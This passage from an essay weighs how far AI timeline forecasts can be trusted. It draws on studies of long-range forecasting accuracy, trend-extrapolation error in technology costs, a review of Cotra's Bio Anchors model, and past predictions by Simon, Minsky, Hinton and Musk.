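For borders, skill held up from five years to ten and fell over the next fifteen. With only three horizons, we can't tell whether it fell gradually or all at once. The nuclear specialists kept more of their advantage. They scored 0.03 against the rule's 0.09 at ten years, and 0.05 against 0.10 at 25. We can learn little from their five-year results, because only one of the 42 cases had come true by then.

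Tetlock and colleagues also fitted smooth curves to the scores and extended them. On this projection, border forecasts would become no better than saying "50%" every time at a horizon of just over fifty years. The projection is weak evidence against a sudden drop in accuracy, because fitting a smooth curve assumes there isn't one.

### How much can so small a study show?

The study has serious limits, which the paper acknowledges. It had few forecasters and only a crude measure of their expertise. Participants spent only about a minute on each country and used a probability scale with nothing between 0 and 10%, which is poorly suited to judging unlikely events. About 65% of all answers were zero.

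There were also very few events to predict. Only three countries on the nuclear list changed status: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. The AUC of 0.97 therefore mostly means that fifteen specialists tended to rank those three countries above the others. That is impressive, since the researchers had left out obvious non-candidates such as Iceland, but the result could have changed if events had gone differently in one or two countries. For example, the specialists on average gave Iran a 52% chance of building a bomb within 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had done so, and then as if Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed. The specialists were still more accurate than the generalists in both cases, but everyone's errors grew sharply in the second.

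The study's most important limitation as evidence about AI forecasts is that the researchers chose subjects that change slowly. They wanted to give long-range forecasters "a sporting chance", so they used only outcomes that changed in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. Forecasters can do well on such questions by expecting most things to stay the same and picking out a few exceptions. Someone who predicts transformative AI within ten years is predicting a great deal of change. The study shows only that forecasting 25 years ahead is sometimes possible.

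Three political scientists who wrote commentaries on the paper suggested why the two subjects differed. Daniel Treisman's view, as Tetlock and colleagues summarise it, is that predictability depends on how regular an event's causes are. A country that wants a bomb has to meet a fairly clear list of conditions, while borders change for many reasons that differ from place to place. Expertise helps most when the causes are regular enough for specialists to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. Treisman also suggests that the effect of economic development on whether a country becomes democratic is easier to forecast over the long range than the short range.

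Etel Solingen suggests that the generalists relied too much on a popular theory that states without reliable protectors eventually arm themselves. Under this theory, countries such as Japan and Saudi Arabia were likely candidates because they had the means and dangerous neighbours. Generalists gave Japan a 10% chance and Saudi Arabia a 14% chance of arming themselves within 25 years, while specialists gave them 5% and 6%. The specialists seem to have paid more attention to domestic politics and sanctions, which held many countries back. The generalists may have applied one big idea too widely, like the futurists in Luu's review.

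Forecasters can also raise their probabilities too little as the horizon lengthens. If an event has a 20% chance of happening in any five-year period, and the periods are independent, its chance over *n* periods is 1 − (1 − 0.2)ⁿ, which is 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. Most participants who gave an event at least a 10% chance within five years raised their later probabilities by less than this formula implies. They seem to have stayed too close to their first number. Someone forecasting AI needn't accept the formula, since the chance of a breakthrough may rise or fall from year to year. But if they give nearly the same probability by 2030 and by 2050, they should be able to explain why a breakthrough is so unlikely between those years.

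### When forecasters choose the questions

*How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) found that Open Philanthropy staff's longer-range forecasts were about as accurate as their shorter-range ones. Staff often attach predictions to the grants they recommend, for example that a charity will have staff in two more countries by a certain date. The paper analysed 743 of these predictions that staff had marked true or false. About half looked no more than two years ahead, and 13% looked four years or more.

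Prieto doubts this shows that accuracy holds up at longer horizons. The staff chose what to predict, and they may have avoided long-range questions that looked too hard. Results from public forecasting sites fit this explanation. On PredictionBook, where users pick their own questions, scores improved as the horizon lengthened. In the Good Judgment Project, where the organisers set the questions, accuracy fell. Results from Metaculus, where users write most of the questions but everyone can answer them, were in between. The staff also graded their own predictions, which may have made the scores too generous at every horizon.

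If Prieto is right, we should be suspicious whenever accuracy seems not to fall as the horizon lengthens, including in Tetlock's nuclear results, because someone may have selected questions that were easy to answer far in advance. Such results may not apply to AGI, since forecasters didn't choose that question for being easy.

Prieto also raises the possibility that a forecast's difficulty depends on something other than calendar time. When staff predict what a research project will find, the difficulty depends on how many steps the research involves and how complicated they are, and it stays much the same if the project runs a year late. This is another reason, besides the number of doublings, not to judge a forecast's difficulty by years alone.

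### One forecaster at ten and twenty years

Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019 both come from his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, so they share a general method. Stuart Armstrong, an AI researcher who was not involved in the marketing study mentioned earlier, recruited volunteers to grade both sets on a five-point scale from "true" to "false".

Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports that nine volunteers graded 172 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, though not all of them graded every one. Each volunteer received the list in a different random order. For 2019, 34 volunteers graded the predictions, and Luu and Karnofsky interpret those grades very differently. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the full results. The percentages are shares of all the grades.

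| Grade | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True or weakly true | 42% | 24% |
| Cannot decide | 12% | 10% |
| False or weakly false | 46% | 67% |

When the horizon doubled, the share of favorable grades fell by almost half. As with the border forecasts, predicting twenty years or more ahead was clearly harder than predicting ten.

Some of the difference may come from the graders. A second group of volunteers graded the 2009 predictions and rated only 30% of them true or weakly true. If the people who graded the 2019 predictions were equally strict, the real decline was only from 30% to 24%. Kurzweil was far more lenient than either group. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he rated 89 of his own 108 predictions for 2009 "entirely correct".

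The predictions for 2019 were probably bolder, too. They included phone calls with three-dimensional images so realistic that people couldn't tell whether the other person was in the room, and artificial touch that was "fully convincing". His theory of accelerating progress led him to expect much more change by the later date. We therefore can't tell from his record whether the later forecasts failed because they looked further ahead or because they predicted more change.

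### A claim five to ten years ahead

Most short timeline claims lie beyond the range where the evidence of forecasting skill is best. The Good Judgment Project covers roughly the first year, and *Expert Political Judgment* covers up to about five years. Beyond five years, the careful evidence comes mainly from 47 sets of hurried answers to questions about nuclear weapons and national borders.

None of these studies shows a sudden drop in accuracy at five or ten years. Critics therefore can't dismiss a seven-year claim just because of its distance, though they can fairly say that few people have demonstrated much skill that far ahead. The border forecasts and Kurzweil's predictions give the defenders some support, since both were more accurate at ten years than at twenty or more. But the nuclear specialists did almost as well at 25 years as at five, and ordinary forecasters in the Good Judgment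 Project had little skill left after one year. Forecasts are usually more accurate over shorter horizons, but how much more depends on the subject and the forecaster.

It is hard to say whether AI is more like the nuclear programmes or the border changes that Tetlock studied. Like a nuclear programme, an AI project needs things that outsiders can partly observe, such as money, computers and skilled people. But by 1988 several countries had built nuclear weapons, so specialists knew what it took. Nobody knows all the steps to AGI, and much of the disagreement about timelines is about what those steps are. In that respect AI seems closer to border changes, where specialists had no advantage. It also lacks the long history of cases that border forecasters could draw on.

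The nuclear specialists also had a different task from AI timeline forecasters. Their high AUCs show that they could tell which countries were likely to build a bomb. An AI timeline is about when one event will happen, so there is nothing to rank, and the probability itself has to be reasonable. If a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance by 2033, we will learn very little about whether 40% was a good estimate by seeing whether AGI arrives by then. We can learn more from the forecaster's calibration on many smaller questions about AI, especially ones that have already resolved.

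## Is a trend extended for a few years more reliable than a story about decades?

People who defend short timelines often contrast a measured trend, extended by a few years, with the stories that futurists told in the 1960s about the year 2000. These forecasts differ in both method and time horizon. Trend extrapolation continues a measured quantity at its past rate, while a narrative forecast tells a causal story of how events will unfold. If the extended trend proves more accurate, either difference could be the reason.

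The table gives an example of each combination.

| Method | A few years ahead | Decades ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | Solar panel prices in 2018, projected in 2013 from past prices | Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model, which extended trends in computing and put transformative AI in the 2050s |
| Narrative forecast | *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 | Kahn and Wiener's 1967 book about the year 2000 |

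Few real forecasts belong wholly to one row. *AI 2027* used measured trends to decide how fast its story should move, and Cotra had to judge how much computing power transformative AI would need, which she could not get from a trend. But we can still use the table to make fair comparisons, within a column to see the effect of method and within a row to see the effect of distance. On Tetlock's border questions, human judgement was worse at 25 years than at ten.

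### Different methods at the same distance

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy. These included the type of technology, its maturity and the kind of publication the forecast came from. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect, with quantitative methods and shorter horizons giving more accurate forecasts. On this evidence, a trend extended for a few years has two separate advantages over a story about decades, its quantitative method and its shorter horizon.

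The study also found that the events experts predicted were the most likely to have happened, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when. AI timelines are about when, so this favors extending trends. However, a forecaster can only extend a trend in something that people have measured, and experts may have had a high success rate partly because they predicted events that were safer bets.

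Carie Mullins, who co-wrote the study, extended the research to 1,055 forecasts in a 2012 report for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the team still couldn't build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed. Method and distance affect average accuracy, but they are little help in judging a particular forecast.

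*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a follow-up that Open Philanthropy commissioned, is the best source for forecasts' success rates at different time horizons. Mullins checked 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, from documents such as United Nations reports and NASA studies. The table leaves out two forecasting methods that had fewer than ten forecasts each.

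| Forecasts | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| **By method** | | |
| Quantitative trends | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trends | 15 of 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 40 of 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% |
| **By distance** | | |
| 10 years | 16 of 47 | 34% |
| 11–20 years | 42 of 128 | 33% |
| More than 20 years | 94 of 260 | 36% |

At these distances, trends did better than stories and much better than experts. But each method's score comes from only a few documents. Almost all the expert forecasts come from one 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, so their 16% success rate may reflect that study more than experts in general. NASA's *Outlook for Space*, which got 19 of 28 forecasts right, greatly raises the score for quantitative trends. Without it, their success rate falls to 37%, about the same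 as for models.

The fairest comparison in the data may be between two NASA documents from the 1970s. *Outlook for Space*, which used quantitative trends, got 68% of its forecasts right, while *A Forecast of Space Technology*, which used qualitative ones, got 41%. The subject, organisation and decade were roughly the same, so the method is a plausible explanation for the gap. The grading may also have contributed, since 79% of the forecasts in *Outlook for Space* took a moderate amount of interpretation to check, compared with 30% in the other document.

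The success rates by distance are more surprising, because forecasts for more than twenty years ahead did no worse than forecasts for ten. The scoring rule probably explains much of this. Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine. The flat success rate shows that errors didn't grow much as a percentage of the forecast's length, but the thirty-year forecasts could still have missed by three times as many years as the ten-year ones.

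Both studies also found that most forecasting methods did better than random guessing. Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the follow-up, writes in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that he doesn't find either study's model of random guessing convincing. Tetlock could calculate how often a random guess would be right because each of his questions had a fixed list of possible answers. With three answers, a guess is right a third of the time. A forecast that some technology will appear by 1995 has no such list, so researchers have to invent a success rate for guessing. This is a good reason to doubt that the methods beat chance, but it doesn't affect comparisons between methods.

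Muehlhauser also warns against drawing major conclusions from the follow-up, partly because it treats every forecast as a claim about when something will first happen. For example, it treats a forecast that the world will have 6.35 billion people in 2000 as a forecast of the year the population first reaches that number. This makes it possible to score near misses, but Muehlhauser says it leads to some odd results.

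### How the error grows when a trend is extended

To see how distance alone affects a forecast's reliability, we need many forecasts made with the same method. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) produced thousands of them by applying one simple rule to the past costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals.

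They work with the logarithm of cost, which falls in a straight line when a technology gets cheaper by the same percentage every year. Their model is a "random walk with drift". Each year, the log of the cost changes by a fixed average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The standard deviation of the shocks, *K*, measures their typical size. The shocks are permanent. If a shortage raises a product's cost by 10% this year, the model's forecasts for all later years are also 10% higher than they would otherwise have been.

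The forecasting rule is to take the latest cost and assume that it will go on changing at its recent average rate. This can go wrong in two ways:

1. New shocks will push the cost off its path. Independent shocks add up in such a way that the variance, the square of the typical error, grows in proportion to time. After *τ* years it is *K*²*τ*.
2. The forecaster doesn't know the true drift and has to estimate it from past changes, which also contain shocks. With *m* yearly changes to average, the variance of the estimate is *K*²/*m*. An error in the yearly rate is repeated every year, so after *τ* years it has grown *τ* times as large and its variance *τ*² times as large, which gives *K*²*τ*²/*m*.

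The total error variance is therefore *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*), and the typical error, or standard error, is its square root. The table shows the standard error for a forecaster with six past yearly changes (seven years of prices) and for one with thirty.

| Years ahead (*τ*) | Standard error with *m* = 6 | Standard error with *m* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0*K* | 2.4*K* |
| 10 | 5.2*K* | 3.7*K* |
| 30 | 13.4*K* | 7.7*K* |

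For solar panels, *K* is about 0.15. A price forecast based on six past changes would typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.6 five years ahead, 2.2 ten years ahead, and 7.5 thirty years ahead. So when the method stays the same, the error grows smoothly with distance, without a jump at five or ten years.

The amount of past data also matters. A ten-year projection from six yearly changes has the same standard error as a seventeen-year projection from thirty. Most of the uncertainty in that ten-year projection comes from not knowing the true rate of change, because the second term of the formula is larger than the first whenever the forecast covers more years than the data. Relative to the evidence behind it, a ten-year projection from six years of change is already long-range.

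Many of the AI trends that people extend are only a few years old. Frequent model releases supply many data points, but in a random walk these mostly don't make up for the short record, because the estimated rate depends only on the first cost, the last cost and the time between them. Twenty measurements over two years give a better idea of how noisy the trend is than two taken at the start and end, but no better an estimate of its long-run rate.

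Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by "hindcasting", or making forecasts from past data. For each technology, they used the five most recent yearly changes as of a past year to make forecasts, then compared these with what happened up to twenty years later. They made more than 6,000 forecasts this way. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, so the typical error was about 1.4 times as large. This is probably because the shocks weren't independent. A year of unusually fast progress tended to be followed by another, so deviations from the trend built up faster. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, their predicted errors matched the actual ones well.

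Forecasts also improved when they used more past data, up to the main test's limit of sixteen yearly changes. This suggests that most of these trends were fairly stable, because the extra data should have made the forecasts worse if old rates of progress had quickly become irrelevant.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues reached similar results with different models in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), which compared several rules on nearly the same data. The best was Wright's law, by which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. A generalised Moore's law, by which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, came close behind. They wrote in their abstract, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), that "technological progress is forecastable". The error grew with the horizon, and each additional year added more error than the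 last. Farmer and Lafond argue that their own model is better at short range because Nagy's team treated departures from the trend as temporary.

When the two laws agree about the future, they shouldn't be counted as independent evidence. Lafond and colleagues found in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) that the laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. If Moore's law predicts too much progress for some technology, Wright's law probably does too. Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress* (2025) brings together a decade of this research at Oxford and sets out an agenda for more.

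### From an error in cost to an error in date

These models predict a cost, so their errors have to be converted into years before they can be compared with errors in an AI timeline, which predicts a date. Suppose a technology gets 10% cheaper every year and buyers will switch to it at a certain price. If today's forecast for 2031 is 10% too low, the technology will reach that price about a year late. In general, the error in the date is roughly the error in the log of the cost divided by the yearly drift, so when the trend is slow, even a small error in cost means a long delay.

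Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, almost in proportion, so AI's fast progress may not make forecasts about it more reliable. The table applies the formula to three of their technologies, again assuming six past yearly changes.

| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | Typical shock (*K*) | Date error for a target 5 years away | 10 years away | 30 years away |
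|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 1.5 years | 2.5 years | 6 years |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | 3 years | 5 years | 13 years |
| Solar panels | 10% | 0.15 | 4.5 years | 8 years | 20 years |

DNA sequencing got cheaper much faster than transistors, but the date it will reach a given price is harder to predict because its progress was so uneven. The error in a predicted date depends on how steady the trend is relative to its speed. The figures are somewhat optimistic because they leave out the tendency of good years to follow good years. With that included, a forecast that a technology will reach a given price in five years is typically off by two to six years, depending on the technology.

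Longer forecasts miss the date by more years, but by a smaller share of the forecast horizon. For transistors, the error falls from about 30% of the horizon at five years to about 21% at thirty. This fits the flat success rates that Mullins found with a 30% margin. Whether longer forecasts are less reliable therefore depends on what people need them for. A historian may not mind if a thirty-year forecast is off by six years, but someone who has to prepare for AGI cares about the error in years, and by that measure the near forecast is clearly better.

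### When a trend changes

A structural break is a lasting change in a trend, such as a cost that stops falling. According to New Space Economy, for example, many American energy forecasts made between 1950 and 1980 missed the improvements in efficiency that followed the oil embargoes of the 1970s. Forecasters could not have predicted from past energy use when an embargo would come.

Several of the technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied had clear breaks in their trends. They didn't model breaks, but their hindcasts include any errors the breaks caused, and the forecasts were still useful. They conclude that breaks are too small and too rare to make forecasting useless. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that trends are worthless because they all end eventually. The end of a trend spoils a forecast only if it comes before the forecast date, and most of these trends didn't end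 within five years.

But the test may make breaks look rarer than they are. The researchers began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period. One was nuclear power, which generally became more expensive. For several decades, forecasts of its costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Dropping such cases makes sense in a study of improving technologies, but it relies on hindsight, because a forecaster watching a cost fall doesn't yet know whether the decline will last.

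There is also slight evidence that trends slow down over long periods. Up to eleven years ahead, the forecasts showed no significant bias, so progress was about as likely to be faster than projected as slower. Beyond that, progress tended to be a little slower than projected, although there is much less data for forecasts that long.

A bigger limitation for AI is that these data mostly cover the cost of making one unit of something. That cost is easy to follow for electricity, because a kilowatt-hour is the same thing in 1980 and 2010. It is harder to follow for television sets, because a modern set is much better than an old one and a simple price series ignores this. Abilities are even harder to track over time. The price of computing power is similar to the costs in the study, but METR's task time horizon, which measures the length of task an AI model can complete, is not. Evidence that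 costs follow steady trends only indirectly supports the idea that abilities do.

### Extending AI trends by thirty years

Cotra's biological anchors model is the "Bio Anchors" report that Luu criticised. It was the most influential AI timeline of the early 2020s, and it shows what can happen when someone extends trends in AI over decades. The method had three steps:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model. Nobody knew, so Cotra used several comparisons with biology, the "anchors". One was the computing capacity of the human brain. Another, far larger, was all the computation that animals' nervous systems had performed in the course of evolution. She gave each anchor a weight and combined them.
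2. Project how much "effective" computation AI developers would have each year. This depends on how much they spend, how cheap computing becomes, and how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result.
3. Find the year in which the available computation reaches the amount needed.

The model's median was in the 2050s. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, reviewed the model in 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thinks Cotra was right about most of what her critics attacked. AI did improve mainly because developers used more computation, and her projections of spending and of the price of computing were close. The strange range of anchors did little harm, because the very high and very low ones roughly cancelled out.

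Cotra's biggest mistake was assuming that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Later estimates by the research group Epoch put the figure at about 200%. Smaller errors in the same direction included leaving out the possibility that developers would train models for longer. Together, these errors explain why effective computation grew 10.7-fold each year instead of the 3.6-fold that Cotra expected.

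A simplified calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. Alexander describes the gap to be closed in the model as about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. Closing it takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, but less than 12 at 10.7-fold growth. The full model is more complicated, but it is also sensitive to the growth rate. When John Crox put Epoch's figures into a later version by Tom Davidson, the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

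Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study, which measured how much less computation it took to match a 2012 image-recognition system called AlexNet. The amount halved about every sixteen months between 2012 and 2019, an improvement of nearly 70% a year. Cotra then lowered the rate because researchers could work directly on a narrow task with a clear benchmark, but nobody could yet test ideas on a transformative model. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and later research found that algorithmic progress can be about ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the improvements.

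If Cotra had used the study's rate unchanged, the simplified calculation would give about 18 years instead of 22. So her adjustment accounts for less than half of the error, and the rest came from the evidence. Part of the problem is that she had only seven years of data from six systems and extended the result over three decades, a source of error that Farmer and Lafond's formula accounts for. But the formula doesn't account for the error from using progress on one task to predict progress on another, however carefully that progress was measured.

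A shorter horizon would not have prevented this mistake. By 2025, five years after the forecast, effective computation would have differed by a factor of more than 200 between the two growth rates. The short-term trend forecast for algorithms failed badly, while those for spending and hardware did well. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

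Cotra's critics had mixed success in finding the model's weak point. Luu and the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist both focused on the assumption that computers would keep getting cheaper, which turned out to be one of the better parts. But Nostalgebraist also complained that a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses, and gave algorithmic progress as another example. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that the model used single values for important inputs instead of ranges. That probably made it overconfident. According to Astral Codex Ten, it gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median. If Cotra had treated the rate of algorithmic progress as very uncertain, the same model would have given early dates more weight.

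A commenter on the Astral Codex Ten review suggests a less flattering explanation, that social pressure had largely determined Cotra's answer in advance. If the figure for algorithms had been higher, she might have adjusted something else to keep the result respectable. The commenter points out that she later shortened her timeline through several changes to the model, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress, so she must have had some freedom to adjust it. Alexander replies that she used the only suitable study available at the time and got nearly everything else right. His reply is persuasive about the algorithms figure, but she may still have been drawn towards dates that seemed reasonable in 2020. Trend models involve enough choices that they can't fully protect a forecaster from this.

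The review also judges the 2050s date too confidently. AI developers' spending and the efficiency of their algorithms have been recorded or carefully estimated, so we can say that Cotra got the first right and the second wrong. We don't yet know whether the date is wrong. Alexander calls it implausible because the corrected model gives 2030 and most forecasters now expect AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. But this only shows that forecasts agree, and some of them rely on the same trends. If AGI needs much more computation than Cotra thought, the corrected model will be wrong too.

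Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, had made a more basic objection. He expected a structural break, in which a new approach to AI would make the whole calculation irrelevant. Alexander finds only two clear changes of pace so far. Around 2010, the computation used in the largest training runs began to grow faster. Around 2024, when developers taught models to reason at length before answering, the length of task that models could complete began to grow faster. Cotra already knew about the first change, and the second affected a quantity that her model didn't track. Both changes sped progress up, so structural breaks can shorten timelines as well as lengthen them.

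In the comments, Alexander turns this into an argument for short timelines. If AI is equally likely to progress more slowly than its trend, at about the same rate, or faster, then there is about a two-thirds chance that it will at least keep up with the trend, which on his reading means AGI within five to ten years. Farmer and Lafond found that, in forecasts up to eleven years ahead, costs were about as likely to fall faster than projected as slower, which gives some support to the even split. But they were forecasting prices, and anyone could check whether a technology had reached a given price. Alexander also needs to know where on the trend AI becomes AGI, and he can't learn that from the trend's past data.

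## What became of earlier claims that human-level AI was five to ten years away?

If short timeline claims are not like the 1967 forecasts about the year 2000, the obvious comparison is with earlier short timeline claims about AI. Critics of short timelines have a well-known reference class, meaning a set of past cases used to judge a new one. It includes predictions by some of the field's founders, and nearly all of them failed. But several of the most famous predictions were not about human-level AI, and one may be a misquotation.

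### A chess champion by 1967

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell were two of the founders of AI research. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, the text of a speech that Simon gave in November 1957, made four predictions for the next ten years:

1. A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
2. A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
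3. A computer would write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

The chess prediction came true thirty years late. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) dates it to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov. The theorem also took decades longer than predicted. The other two are harder to judge, because people can disagree about which critics count and how much aesthetic value is "considerable". Simon never accepted that he had been wrong. When a computer scientist wrote to him about the chess prediction, in Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), he called all four "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

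None of the four predictions was about human-level AI. Simon did say that computers would handle the same range of problems as the human mind, but he said only that this would happen "in a visible future". In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Twenty years is not a short timeline, and he added that people would keep an economic advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment.

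### Did Minsky say "three to eight years"?

The best-known claim that human-level AI was only years away appeared in *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. It quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT, a founder of the field, as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". He said the machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Other researchers reportedly thought this was too optimistic and said it would take fifteen years. No such machine existed by either deadline.

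Minsky denied having said it. According to histories of AI that Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal soon after the article appeared, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who helped lead the robot project, said that Darrach had described demonstrations that never took place. The article also misspells the name of the robot, Shakey, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald".

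Minsky recalled believing at the time that AI might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of him saying so before 1981, so Minsky may have remembered his views as more cautious than they were. He was certainly optimistic, writing in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". That prediction also failed, but a generation is much longer than eight years. The *Life* quotation is too doubtful to count as a documented short claim.

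### Radiologists and self-driving cars

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop deep learning and later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he allowed for 10 years "at most".

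AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Hinton's forecast as missed because the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. But the number of radiologists is a poor test of what he predicted. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from his advice to stop training radiologists. Diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time, and the law also protects the job. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs*, a post on an effective altruism forum, looked at ten AI imaging products and found none that patients could legally use themselves.

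Hinton has since said that he meant only image analysis, but he was too early even about that. Nearly ten years after the speech, most radiology models still looked for a single condition in a single type of scan. As Gans explains, a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a small part of a day's work.

Elon Musk's forecasts of self-driving Teslas had even shorter horizons. In December 2015 he expected "complete autonomy in approximately two years". In April 2019 he promised "over a million robotaxis on the road" within about fifteen months. Every year from 2020 to 2023, he said Tesla would reach full self-driving, or something close to it, by the end of that year.

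Musk later forecast that owners could add their cars to Tesla's robotaxi network in 2026 (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla will start adding vehicles it doesn't directly own*). Tesla has also pushed that date back, to the second quarter of 2027, and only for areas its robotaxis already serve (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). In December 2026, Musk was still "99% confident" that unsupervised driving would work everywhere on Earth the next year, according to the headline of Ehsan's *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (2026).

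By November 2026, Tesla was running taxis with no human supervisor on board in eight metropolitan areas of Texas and Florida. In October 2014, Musk had expected that by 2023 people would be able to sleep in a car while it drove them to their destination. If Tesla's taxis count, he was about two years too early, and one of his longest forecasts was also one of his better ones. His two-year forecast from 2015 missed by much more. So a short-range forecast can still be far off if the forecaster misjudges how much work is left.

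### How many short claims were there?

The table compares these cases with the kind of claim made today. It also includes a claim by John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project in 1963. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that McCarthy's goal had been to build "a fully intelligent machine in a decade".

| Claim | About human-level AI? | Horizon | Is the record reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
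| Simon and Newell, 1957 | No: chess, mathematics, music and psychology | 10 years | Yes |
| McCarthy, 1963 | Yes | 10 years | Doubtful: Moravec reported it in 1988 |
| Minsky, 1970 | Yes | 3–8 years | Doubtful: Minsky denied it |
| Hinton, 2016 | No: radiology | 5 years, or 10 at most | Yes |
| Musk, 2014 onwards | No: driving | Mostly 1–3 years | Yes |

None of these is a reliably recorded claim that human-level AI would arrive within ten years. There were probably other predictions, but Muehlhauser found fewer than the field's reputation suggests. Hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and people often exaggerate how strong it was. After about 1973, few experts discussed the possibility of human-level AI in the medium term, partly because they remembered the earlier failures. A second wave of excitement in the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that did one specialised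 job.

Even when optimism about AI was at its peak, the optimists may not have represented the field. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level AI within twenty years, while 42% thought it would take more than fifty. It is therefore misleading to say that experts have been promising human-level AI within ten years since the 1950s.

### Always twenty years away?

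A related complaint is that forecasts keep placing human-level AI the same number of years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this with 95 predictions. Of the 62 they labelled as coming from experts, 21 gave a date 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. If forecasters were responding to progress, the distance should shrink as AI got closer. A constant distance suggests that they were choosing dates near enough to be interesting but too far off to embarrass them.

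The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to be a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column used to identify experts almost certainly recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument. Some people, including Kurzweil, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

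When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, the clustering was weaker but still present, with 36% of them falling 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54% among researchers working specifically on AGI but only 27% among other AI researchers. He called the data "incredibly sparse". The forecasts also come from a narrow set of people. Of the 65 that Muehlhauser sorted, 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s and 23 from one writer's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Only five came from the first AI scientists, which is too few to show that forecasters have kept predicting human-level AI the same number of years away for half a century.

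The finding is also weak evidence about short timelines, because most predictions in the cluster were for dates more than ten years ahead. A forecaster who always predicts human-level AI in twenty years never makes a short-timeline claim. Some recent forecasters have instead moved their dates closer, as Cotra did after her 2020 model.

### How much should the record count?

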